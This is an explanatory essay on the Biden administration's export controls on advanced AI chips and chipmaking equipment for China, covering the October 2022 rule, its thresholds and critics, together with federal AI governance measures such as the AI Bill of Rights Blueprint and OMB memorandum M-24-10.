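# The Biden administration's semiconductor export controls and AI regulation: goals, design and objections

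## Chips, computing power and the legal powers in place by 2021

Between 2021 and January 2025, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. At home, it wrote the first US federal rules aimed at the most capable AI models. Both policies were based on the idea that computing power is the part of AI a government can most easily count and, up to a point, withhold. Both also relied mostly on powers that a later president could use for other purposes.

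### Why AI takes so many chips

Large AI models spend most of their computation multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). Graphics processors (GPUs), first built to draw video games, do many of these multiplications at once, and Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market for data-centre GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a special unit, added by Nvidia in 2017, that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds a third in one tick of the chip's clock. Each of the 16 results takes four multiply-and-add steps, so the unit completes 64 steps per tick, and a chip contains hundreds of these units.

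Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's performance is measured in operations per second. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight (a number the model learns) per token (a word fragment) of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. An Nvidia A100, the leading AI chip at the time, might sustain 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take about a century on one A100 and about five weeks on a thousand.

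But the thousand chips have to work together. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an A100 holds at most 80, so even running the finished model requires several chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that fast links between chips distinguish a data-centre processor from an equally fast one in a games console. The first chip rule, in October 2022, therefore set a threshold for link speed as well as for calculation speed.

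Memory is also a constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. By the estimates they cite, demand from large models grew faster than either, doubling every six to ten months. Developers therefore had to buy more chips as well as better ones.

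### From design file to finished chip

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, spread over many countries, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The first stage is design. Nvidia and its US rival AMD design AI chips but own no chip factories. Their engineers arrange tens of billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which comes almost entirely from Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics. All three are headquartered in the United States, though Germany's Siemens owns Mentor. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, many of them from Arm in Britain.

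The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The industry calls each manufacturing generation a "node" and labels it in nanometres (nm). Each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area. In January 2021 only three companies manufactured at the most advanced nodes: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Intel mostly made chips it had designed itself and, by Khan's account, was falling behind, so the American designers depended on factories abroad.

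Inside the factory, machines deposit a thin film on a disc of silicon, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project a circuit pattern onto it through a mask and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, then repeat the process for each layer. The projection step, called lithography, limits how fine the pattern can be. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are about the size of a bus and cost around $150 million each. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older deep-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced of which are the argon fluoride immersion type, can still produce chips slightly behind the most advanced. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made most HBM, and TSMC did much of the advanced packaging.

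The table gives market shares from about 2021, taken from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* and a comment CSET submitted to the US government.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics | US 96% |
| Licensed circuit designs | Arm, several US firms | US 52%, UK 43% |
| Logic chips below 10 nm | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan 92%, US 0% |
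| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands 100% |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands 91%, Japan 9% |
| Resist-processing tools | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan 96% |
| Plasma deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research | US 91% |
| Memory chips of all kinds | Samsung, SK Hynix | South Korea 41%, US 5% |

A large share does not by itself give a government a way to block supply. Kleinhans (2022) describes the perfect chokepoint as an indispensable product controlled by very few companies, ideally one, in a business that newcomers can hardly enter. EUV fits this description exactly, because a manufacturer cannot advance beyond 7 nm without it. Design software fits less well despite the 96 per cent share, because software and licensed designs are easier to transfer than physical equipment, according to Lin. Factory machines are also harder to smuggle than finished chips, which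 fit in a pocket. The machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's engineers to install them, and Khan knew of no case in which they had been diverted inside China.

China was weak at the strongest chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Its best foundries made a small quantity of 14 nm chips, three generations and six years behind the 5 nm chips then in production elsewhere. The Chinese government was spending about $15 billion a year on chip subsidies, but only 8 per cent of an initial $12.7 billion went to equipment and materials, compared with 65 per cent to factories and 17 per cent to chip designers.

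Khan based a two-part policy on this map. He argued that the United States and its allies should first deny Chinese factories advanced equipment, so that China would keep importing its best chips. They should then use that dependence selectively, blocking sales for weapons and repressive surveillance while allowing ordinary commercial sales. He warned the United States against acting alone where foreign suppliers existed, because Chinese buyers would switch to them and American firms would lose the revenue.

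### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the procedure. An exporter first looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. The reason and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence, unless a standing exception applies. A product that is not on the list may still need a licence because of its buyer or intended use, for example if it is going to a weapons programme.

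In 2019 only 0.4 per cent of US exports by value, $6.3 billion, required a licence. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year, approved 85.2 per cent, denied just over 1 per cent and returned the rest without action. These figures somewhat understate the effect of licensing, because exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply.

The effect of each control depends heavily on its review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy assess each sale, and disputes can go through committees up to the president. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Khan observed that case-by-case review of chipmaking equipment for China typically ended in approval, and so had little effect.

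The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. The restriction often covers all goods under BIS's jurisdiction. BIS began the list in 1997 for buyers with links to weapons of mass destruction and later widened it to anyone whose activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy. By the 2020 fiscal year it held 1,644 names. An interagency committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add an organisation, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it poses a significant risk.

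The foreign direct product rule extends these powers beyond goods of US origin. It gives the United States jurisdiction over an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory that depends on certain US equipment. Because every advanced chip factory uses American machines, a rule of this type can cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

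The legal foundation is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no end date, unlike earlier statutes that expired every few years. It lets the government control goods as well as certain activities of US citizens and companies anywhere in the world, including support for foreign military intelligence services. It also required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to require licences for sending them to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In 2018 BIS listed 14 broad candidates, including AI and microprocessors, but industry asked for narrow rules and got them. One early rule covered only software for automating the analysis of geospatial images.

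Controlling allies' sales is a separate problem. Unlike its Cold War predecessor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate dual-use export controls, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

### What a president can do at home

Export law gives the president no general power over AI inside the United States. Without a new statute, a president who wants such power must rely on existing statutes and on authority over the executive branch.

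Presidents usually act through executive orders, which are signed instructions to federal agencies that have legal force only to the extent that the Constitution or an existing law provides it. An order can tell agencies how to use AI themselves, what to require of suppliers, what guidance to publish and which of their existing powers to use. It cannot appropriate money, or create a new licensing regime for private companies without existing legal authority.

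Two statutes extend what a president can do by executive order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the government to put its contracts ahead of a manufacturer's other orders, finance production and require companies to supply information about the industrial base. The 2023 executive order on AI later used that last power to make developers report on models above a training-compute threshold. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies once a president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit nearly all foreign economic transactions, with exceptions for certain humanitarian donations and informational materials. It covers an American cloud company's dealings with foreign customers but not a purely domestic use of AI.

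A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and agencies can withdraw guidance almost as fast. A regulation that has gone through public notice and comment is harder to undo, because the agency ordinarily has to repeat the process to repeal it and defend its reasons in court. Export controls mostly lack that protection because ECRA exempts them from the notice-and-comment requirement. BIS has a practical argument for secrecy, since advance warning would give a target time to stockpile or set up aliases, but the exemption also lets a later administration remove a control quickly.

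Such measures need not be short-lived. The Congressional Research Service recounts that emergency declarations kept the export control system itself in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, because Congress had let the underlying statute lapse and each president chose to continue the controls.

### Controls before 2021

The closest precedent for the chip rules dates from the Obama administration. The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeon processors to the Chinese company Inspur for certain supercomputer projects. Intel applied and Commerce refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security put China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*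 (2015) explains that the university had used American parts to build its Tianhe supercomputers, which US officials believed served "nuclear explosive activities".

The university kept buying after 2015, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) recorded that it had procured goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses missing from the list. CSIS calls the 2015 policy "completely ineffective" against indirect sales, since the university went on to build new supercomputers with the banned Xeons. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* relays a *Wall Street Journal* finding that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, on the list since 1997, was still using Intel and Nvidia chips, according to the laboratory's own research papers. Controls on named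 buyers work poorly when the product is small, is sold openly and passes through many intermediaries.

The Trump administration's campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, exposed a different gap. After BIS listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019, foreign foundries could still make chips to Huawei's designs. In May 2020 BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover those chips, and in August it widened the rule again to cover any transaction in which Huawei took part as buyer, intermediary or end user. The rule was far easier to enforce than controls on resale because BIS had to police a handful of foundries rather than thousands of resellers. By CSIS's account, it devastated HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, and drove it out of the market for several years.

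BIS treated SMIC, China's largest foundry, more leniently. It listed the company in December 2020 but applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely capable" of producing chips at 10 nm or below. Much factory equipment works across several generations of chips, so that wording left much of it open to sale. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul, both Republicans, told the Commerce Secretary that the rule would be "utterly ineffective".

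The most consequential restriction on SMIC came from the Dutch government, which decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. Khan judged that this capped Chinese factories at 7 nm. *A Seismic Shift*, from CSIS, quotes a 2021 interview in which ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that export controls would force China towards self-sufficiency and that Western suppliers would lose the market within 15 years. Khan thought China would need at least a decade to build a commercial EUV machine and might never manage it. The two forecasts are fairly close, and differ mainly over whether a delay of ten or fifteen years is worth losing the market.

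Biden's first move in this field followed the older pattern of restricting named buyers. In April 2021 BIS added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the chip designer Phytium, to the Entity List (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). According to business records described by the University of Colorado (2021), one of Phytium's founding shareholders was the Tianjin supercomputing centre that BIS had listed in 2015. Senator Tom Cotton and McCaul wanted broader controls, with licences required for design software going to any organisation with ties to the Chinese government and a matching foreign direct product rule. In June the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had not yet set out an export control strategy.

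## October 2022: the case for a larger lead and the first chip rule

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the administration's strategy in a speech at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022. According to the White House text, he said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment and that the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

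A government content with a fixed lead can allow exports of each generation of chips once its own companies have moved on, while one that wants the largest possible lead can leave its performance limit unchanged as technology advances elsewhere. Gregory Allen, who analysed the October rule for CSIS, believed the administration meant to hold its limits constant so that the gap between China and everyone else would grow over time.

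Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official whose law practice represents many of the affected companies, thought Sullivan's speech changed what "national security" meant in export control (Schneider and Zhang, 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*). By his account, Cold War controls had the strategic purpose of holding back the Soviet bloc. After the Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996, governments mostly controlled items with an identifiable link to weapons and avoided singling out countries. Sullivan revived strategic controls for commercial technologies that could strengthen both an economy and an army.

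### The four pillars

Export controls were part of a wider programme. Sullivan's four pillars were investing in science and technology, recruiting skilled people, protecting technological advantages, and working more closely with allies. The main investment was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed in August. It provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States.

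The Act also limited what subsidised companies could do in China. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of an event held two weeks after the speech, the National Security Council official Tarun Chhabra describes these "guardrails". A company that took the grants or the tax credit accepted restrictions on investing in leading-edge chip production in China, and some limits on new or larger factories there for older chips if the chips would be exported. The first restriction protected the American lead, and the second was meant to keep the world from relying more on Chinese factories for older chips.

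Chhabra also gave two tests for deciding what to control. China should find the technology slow and costly to reproduce, and no foreign company should be able to take the lost sales. He thought chipmaking equipment passed the first test especially well. He acknowledged that meeting the second test required the cooperation of allies.

In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, William Reinsch objected that Sullivan had ignored the cost to high-tech companies that depend on export revenue. American policy had long favoured "higher fences around a smaller number of items", and he feared that abandoning that approach would most hurt the companies the government was counting on for new technology.

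### From private letters to a public rule

BIS had restricted some chip sales to China before Sullivan spoke. It can require a licence by writing to a single company, and in August it wrote to Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia told investors on 31 August that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 or its successor, the H100, to Chinese customers, and that up to $400 million in sales was at risk, as Fortune (2022) reported. AMD had to stop sending its MI250 to China. Nvidia's letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

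The public rule followed on 7 October. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) named several ways in which China was using advanced computing:

- to design and test weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, and hypersonic missiles
- to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems
- to monitor and track its own citizens.

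These purposes would by themselves justify refusing sales to armed forces, weapons laboratories and police. But BIS restricted the whole country because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state's policy of removing barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and commerce. Earlier limits on American citizens and companies generally applied only if they knew their work was contributing to a forbidden use. BIS argued that military-civil fusion made this hard to know.

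Allen pointed to the 2015 restrictions on Intel's Xeon chips, which Chinese military buyers had evaded through shell companies. He concluded that the administration had given up trying to separate civilian from military buyers, at least for the best AI chips. Even an American company running a data centre in China could no longer import them freely. The Xeon case supports Allen on the difficulty of enforcement, but it shows less about how much the Chinese military would lose under the new controls. BIS gave no estimate of how many controlled chips were going to military work.

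BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, and Wolf thought one reason was probably fear of stockpiling. He also found it "awkward" that the rule took effect immediately, because companies had no time to work out how it would affect their supply chains. According to Allen, Chinese buyers had expected controls on factory equipment and were already stockpiling it, buying far more than they needed.

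### Two conditions for a chip

A chip bound for China needed a licence if it met thresholds for both computing speed and interconnect speed. BIS calculated computing speed by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Later rules call this measure total processing performance (TPP). The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting all data moving between the chip and other chips except working memory.

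Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If it can do both, the higher score counts. BIS excluded gains from "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised speed.

The A100's data sheet, published by NVIDIA (2021), shows how closely the limits followed that product. Without sparsity, the chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

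312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, which gives the same score. Its NVLink connection carries 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore exceeded the performance limit by 4 per cent and exactly met the limit on connection speed.

This control applied only to chips that met both conditions. Chhabra explained that officials had combined the two measures because of what large groups of linked chips can do for language models and weapons development. But a manufacturer could avoid the control by lowering either measure. Nvidia soon did so for Chinese customers, reducing the A100's interconnect speed while keeping all of its calculating speed.

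BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for chips above both limits. It also used the foreign direct product rule to extend the licence requirement to China-bound chips that any company made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. Computers containing such chips needed a licence too.

### Supercomputers, listed organisations and American staff

A second set of controls depended on what the buyer was building. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. About 5,100 A100s, each running at its top 64-bit speed of 19.5 trillion operations per second, would reach the 64-bit limit. Anyone who knew that certain chips or computers would help to build, run or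 repair such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the chips fell below the two limits for AI processors. No standing exception applied, so even a routine spare part could need approval.

BIS also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium, and the surveillance and AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. It extended the foreign direct product rule to these organisations because many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology are made outside the United States. By Allen's reading, the change prevented them from having any chip made abroad, however simple.

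The third control in this group required "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even when the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside US control. The 2018 export control law lets the government restrict American support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS used that power by declaring that helping advanced chip production could amount to such support.

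The rule's restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October and had immediate effects. In a study of the rule's impact on industry, CSIS reported that ASML had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while the company reviewed the rule. At least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip companies were US citizens, and some had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

### Thresholds for chip factories

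BIS controlled factories according to the chips they produced. The limits differed for logic chips, which process data, and for two kinds of memory.

| Type of chip | Main use | Factory threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processing | Non-planar transistors, or a 16/14 nm node or below |
| DRAM | Short-term working memory | 18 nm half-pitch or below |
| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

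Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface, which gives better control of the current than a flat design. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines in a memory chip. The layers in NAND are stacked memory cells.

Exporters now needed a licence to send some advanced thin-film deposition machines anywhere in China. For a factory above one of the thresholds, they needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, including old or basic equipment. They also needed one for chipmaking tools, materials and software if they did not know what the factory made. These requirements closed much of the gap that the 2020 restrictions on SMIC had left for equipment usable across several generations of chips.

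According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), license applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while officials would judge those for multinational companies' factories case by case. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year permission to continue their Chinese operations. Until 7 April 2023, BIS also let most foreign companies keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

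Allen thought the controls were meant to push China back as well as stop its progress. SMIC's existing 14 nm line and the most advanced factories of YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND memory, depended on American spare parts and engineers. He expected production to slow and perhaps stop without them.

### Four connected chokepoints

When only the August letters were public, critics had a good argument against them. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to an estimate from Fubon Securities cited by Allen. Chinese designers could not compete, partly because they had too few customers to spread their costs over. Programmers also had little reason to leave CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its chips. A ban on Nvidia would give the Chinese designers those customers. It would also encourage Chinese companies to build an alternative to CUDA, which might later take business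 from Nvidia in other countries.

Allen accepted this reasoning but thought the October rule answered it. A protected market helps a chip designer only if someone can manufacture the design, and the rule restricted each step that would make this possible:

1. Chinese AI companies could not buy the best foreign chips.
2. Chinese designers could not have equivalent chips made abroad, because foreign foundries use American machines and the designs usually depend on American software. A foundry that accepted the order would risk its own supply of equipment.
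3. Chinese foundries could not buy the American equipment needed to make those chips at home.
4. Chinese toolmakers could not buy the American components needed to replace that equipment.

He described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". Its design was more coherent than a ban on Nvidia's sales alone. For example, a chip designer might use pirated software and a Chinese foundry, but that foundry could no longer get American machines or support.

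The answer works only while Chinese factories cannot make competitive AI chips in quantity, and in 2022 there was already some reason to doubt that this would last. SMIC had announced production at 7 nm without EUV machines, though CSIS called this unverified, and Chinese companies were working on ways to get more out of packaging and older lithography equipment. If a Chinese foundry could make good enough chips, the ban on Nvidia would give Chinese designers the customers they had lacked.

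Allen supported the policy but wanted it to go further. BIS had not listed Cambricon, a capable Chinese AI chip designer whose customers included suppliers of military supercomputers. Chinese companies could still buy controlled chips for data centres outside China. He imagined several of them ordering 10 per cent more chips than they needed in dozens of places and smuggling the surplus into China. Congress had increased the BIS budget, but most of the extra money was for unrelated work.

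BIS did address one enforcement problem that day. Its officers cannot inspect a Chinese company's use of American goods without Beijing's cooperation, and delays in getting it had protected suspect buyers. Under a new policy, if the Chinese government blocked an inspection for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After a further 60 days without cooperation, BIS could add the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 organisations to the Unverified List at the same time.

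### Military aims and civilian scope

Wolf agreed that the overwhelming majority of uses for the newly controlled items were commercial. The United States already barred exports to China of anything designed or modified for a military purpose, so the new rule covered ordinary commercial goods. These goods were indirectly connected to weapons, since modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, which require particular machines, software and expertise. He still thought the rule was well tailored. It left older chips largely alone, and he saw no sign of a purely economic motive.

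Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony" and suppress Chinese companies, according to Macau Daily Times' *Gov't lashes out at latest US export controls on chips* (2022). She said the controls broke international trade rules and would "isolate and backfire" on the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce said they harmed American exporters as well as Chinese companies, as Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022) reported.

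Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the danger was plain. In *China ‘crystal clear’ it will use computer chips ‘to harm us’*, Boak (2022) quotes her as saying that China would use the technology for surveillance and cyber attacks, and to harm the United States and its allies. In another interview she called the rule "our defensive strategy".

The administration's statements support both a military and an economic reading of the controls. BIS wrote about weapons and repression, but Sullivan had also described computing as a source of economic growth. The aim of keeping the largest possible lead also has no obvious limit based on military need.

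The chip limits support the same conclusion. Simulations of nuclear weapons rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, where the A100 scores only 1,248 (19.5 × 64). It exceeds the 4,800 threshold at the lower precisions that AI developers use. The supercomputer control therefore fits the nuclear purpose well, while the chip control mainly limits AI. AI has military uses too, but a rule that slows all advanced AI in China also slows its commercial AI. Officials could honestly regard this as a necessary side effect of denying China military technology, and Chinese companies could just as reasonably see it as economic containment.

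### Acting without allies

A week before the rule appeared, Chhabra said that it made no sense to restrict a technology if a foreign company would make the sale instead. The administration then acted without a commitment from any ally to impose similar controls. Officials admitted at the time that the U.S. controls would lose effect if other countries did not join.

The danger was greater for equipment than for AI chips. No foreign company sold an AI chip that could readily replace Nvidia's, and the foreign direct product rule covered most chips that might. In equipment, ASML and Tokyo Electron were strong competitors in several kinds of machine. Some companies warned that Chinese factories would switch suppliers and that foreign manufacturers might remove American parts from their products to escape the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies,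 asked for targeted enforcement in collaboration with international partners, according to Deccan Herald (2022).

Defenders answered that negotiating a joint agreement would have taken too long, giving China time to prepare and to divide the allies, and that the United States needed to act while it still had the advantage. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, expected a deal with the important allies before their companies could develop substitutes for American technology. Reinsch was less confident. The allies had imposed controls on Russia in response to an invasion, and he doubted that governments would be as united over a long competition with China. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023, so Estevez's expectation was better founded than it had looked in October 2022.

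### Self-sufficiency and lost leverage

ASML's chief executive had already predicted that controls would make China self-sufficient within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former independent director of SMIC, expected a delay of "two to five years, not 10". At the Communist Party congress that October, President Xi Jinping promised to move faster on major national technology projects.

China had already been trying for years to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, but the rule changed the incentives of private buyers. A Chinese chipmaker that can no longer get an American machine has a reason to buy a Chinese one and help improve it. This is the same objection as the one about Nvidia's customers, applied to factory equipment, and the restriction on components was the administration's only direct answer to it.

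Those who doubted that China could catch up pointed to the size of the task. Boston Consulting Group had estimated that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. Taiwan and South Korea had built their industries with foreign equipment and on-site foreign engineers, and China's plans had also relied on acquiring foreign technology. CSIS thought these obstacles would make it very hard for China to overtake the leaders in the foreseeable future, but warned that the Chinese government would spend heavily to evade the controls.

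Another criticism concerned timing. Khan had wanted to block equipment but keep selling China most chips, which would have preserved China's dependence on them as leverage. The October rule blocked both the equipment and the best AI chips. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this a bet that weakening China's technology immediately was worth more than keeping leverage for later. It judged the bet sound in the short term but argued that American chokepoints would become vulnerable over time, especially if foreign suppliers filled the gaps.

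Allen replied that the administration was using up some of its power to preserve the rest, and that the CHIPS Act was the other half of this effort. This argument has some merit, because a chokepoint that will weaken anyway loses value while a government waits to use it. But once Chinese companies had lost the best chips and machines, Washington could no longer deter Beijing by threatening to take them away, though it could offer to restore them.

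## October 2022 to 2024: protections against harmful automated decisions

On 4 October 2022, three days before the chip rule, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It addressed a different AI risk, the harm that automated decisions could already do to Americans. Hiring software that learns from a company's past choices can repeat past discrimination. Deleting race from the data does not prevent this, because a model can infer race from other details, such as a postcode. A lender that relies on a model can refuse a borrower for reasons nobody can explain. A wrong prediction may lead a hospital to deny a patient treatment or the police to suspect an innocent person.

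### A white paper and a voluntary framework

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out five principles, which Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, lists by name:

- **Safe and effective systems:** developers should consult the people affected, test before release and keep monitoring afterwards.
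- **Freedom from algorithmic discrimination:** systems should not treat people worse because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.
- **Data privacy:** people should have a say in how others use their data, with protections built in from the start.
- **Notice and explanation:** people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

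According to its disclaimer, the Blueprint was non-binding and did not represent US government policy. Winters was counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that published proposals for how the White House could implement the principles.

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and supports the other three. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could fail. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and what to do about them.

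A bank with a lending model, for example, would put an executive in charge (govern) and identify the applicants the model might wrongly refuse (map). It would then compare error rates between groups (measure), and retrain or withdraw the model if the gap was too large (manage). NIST let each organisation decide what gap was acceptable.

### Duties for federal agencies

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the broad AI order that Biden signed on 30 October, cited both documents as steps to build on. Its eight principles included civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Apart from its reporting duties for developers of the largest models, the order relied mainly on enforcing existing law to protect people against private companies. Biden had more power over federal agencies, and he told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB)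 to write rules for them.

OMB director Shalanda Young issued the rules on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum usually called M-24-10. It defined two categories of AI that required safeguards and listed uses that agencies had to presume fell into them (Young, 2024).

| Category | Test | Examples of presumed uses |
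|---|---|---|
| Safety-impacting | The AI's output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets | Controlling dams or power grids, moving vehicles, diagnosing patients |
| Rights-impacting | The output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to vital services | Forecasting crime, screening job applicants, scoring credit, deciding benefits |

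Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to these uses or stop using the AI. Each agency also had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer to promote AI and manage its risks. Each had to publish an inventory of its AI uses every year.

Agencies had three ways around the deadline. The chief AI officer could find, after a documented risk assessment, that a use on the list did not meet the definition. The officer could also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate either power and had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days. Finally, OMB could grant one extension of up to a year.

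Young's memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), added purchasing rules in September. *OMB Issues Guidance on Responsible AI Acquisition* (Friedland, 2024) lists the memorandum's three aims as managing risk and performance, promoting competition among suppliers and getting agencies to work together. Contracts gave the government some influence over private developers. By 2025, contractors had helped build 72 per cent of the AI systems in full use whose origins agencies disclosed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

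### How the rules applied to a fraud detector

The Veterans Benefits Administration uses AI to help detect fraudulent changes to the bank accounts that receive veterans' payments, as the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, reported. Suppose a system of this kind scores each request to change an account, and staff hold the payment if the score is high. Under M-24-10 the agency would have gone through these steps:

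1. **Classify the use.** Detecting fraud against government services was on the rights-impacting list, so the safeguards applied unless the chief AI officer made a documented finding that the system did not meet the definition.
2. **Assess the impact.** The agency had to record the system's purpose, a measure of its benefit (such as the value of thefts prevented), the people it might harm, and the source and quality of its data. It was not to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.
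3. **Test it.** Tests had to resemble real conditions and show whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. The agency also had to check whether other data could act as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.
4. **Consult and review.** Nobody had to consult suspected fraudsters, but the agency was to consider asking outside experts or civil society groups. An official or board with no direct part in developing the system then had to review it.
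5. **Supervise it in use.** Staff needed training so that they would not simply defer to the score. The agency had to monitor the system and repeat the tests at least once a year.
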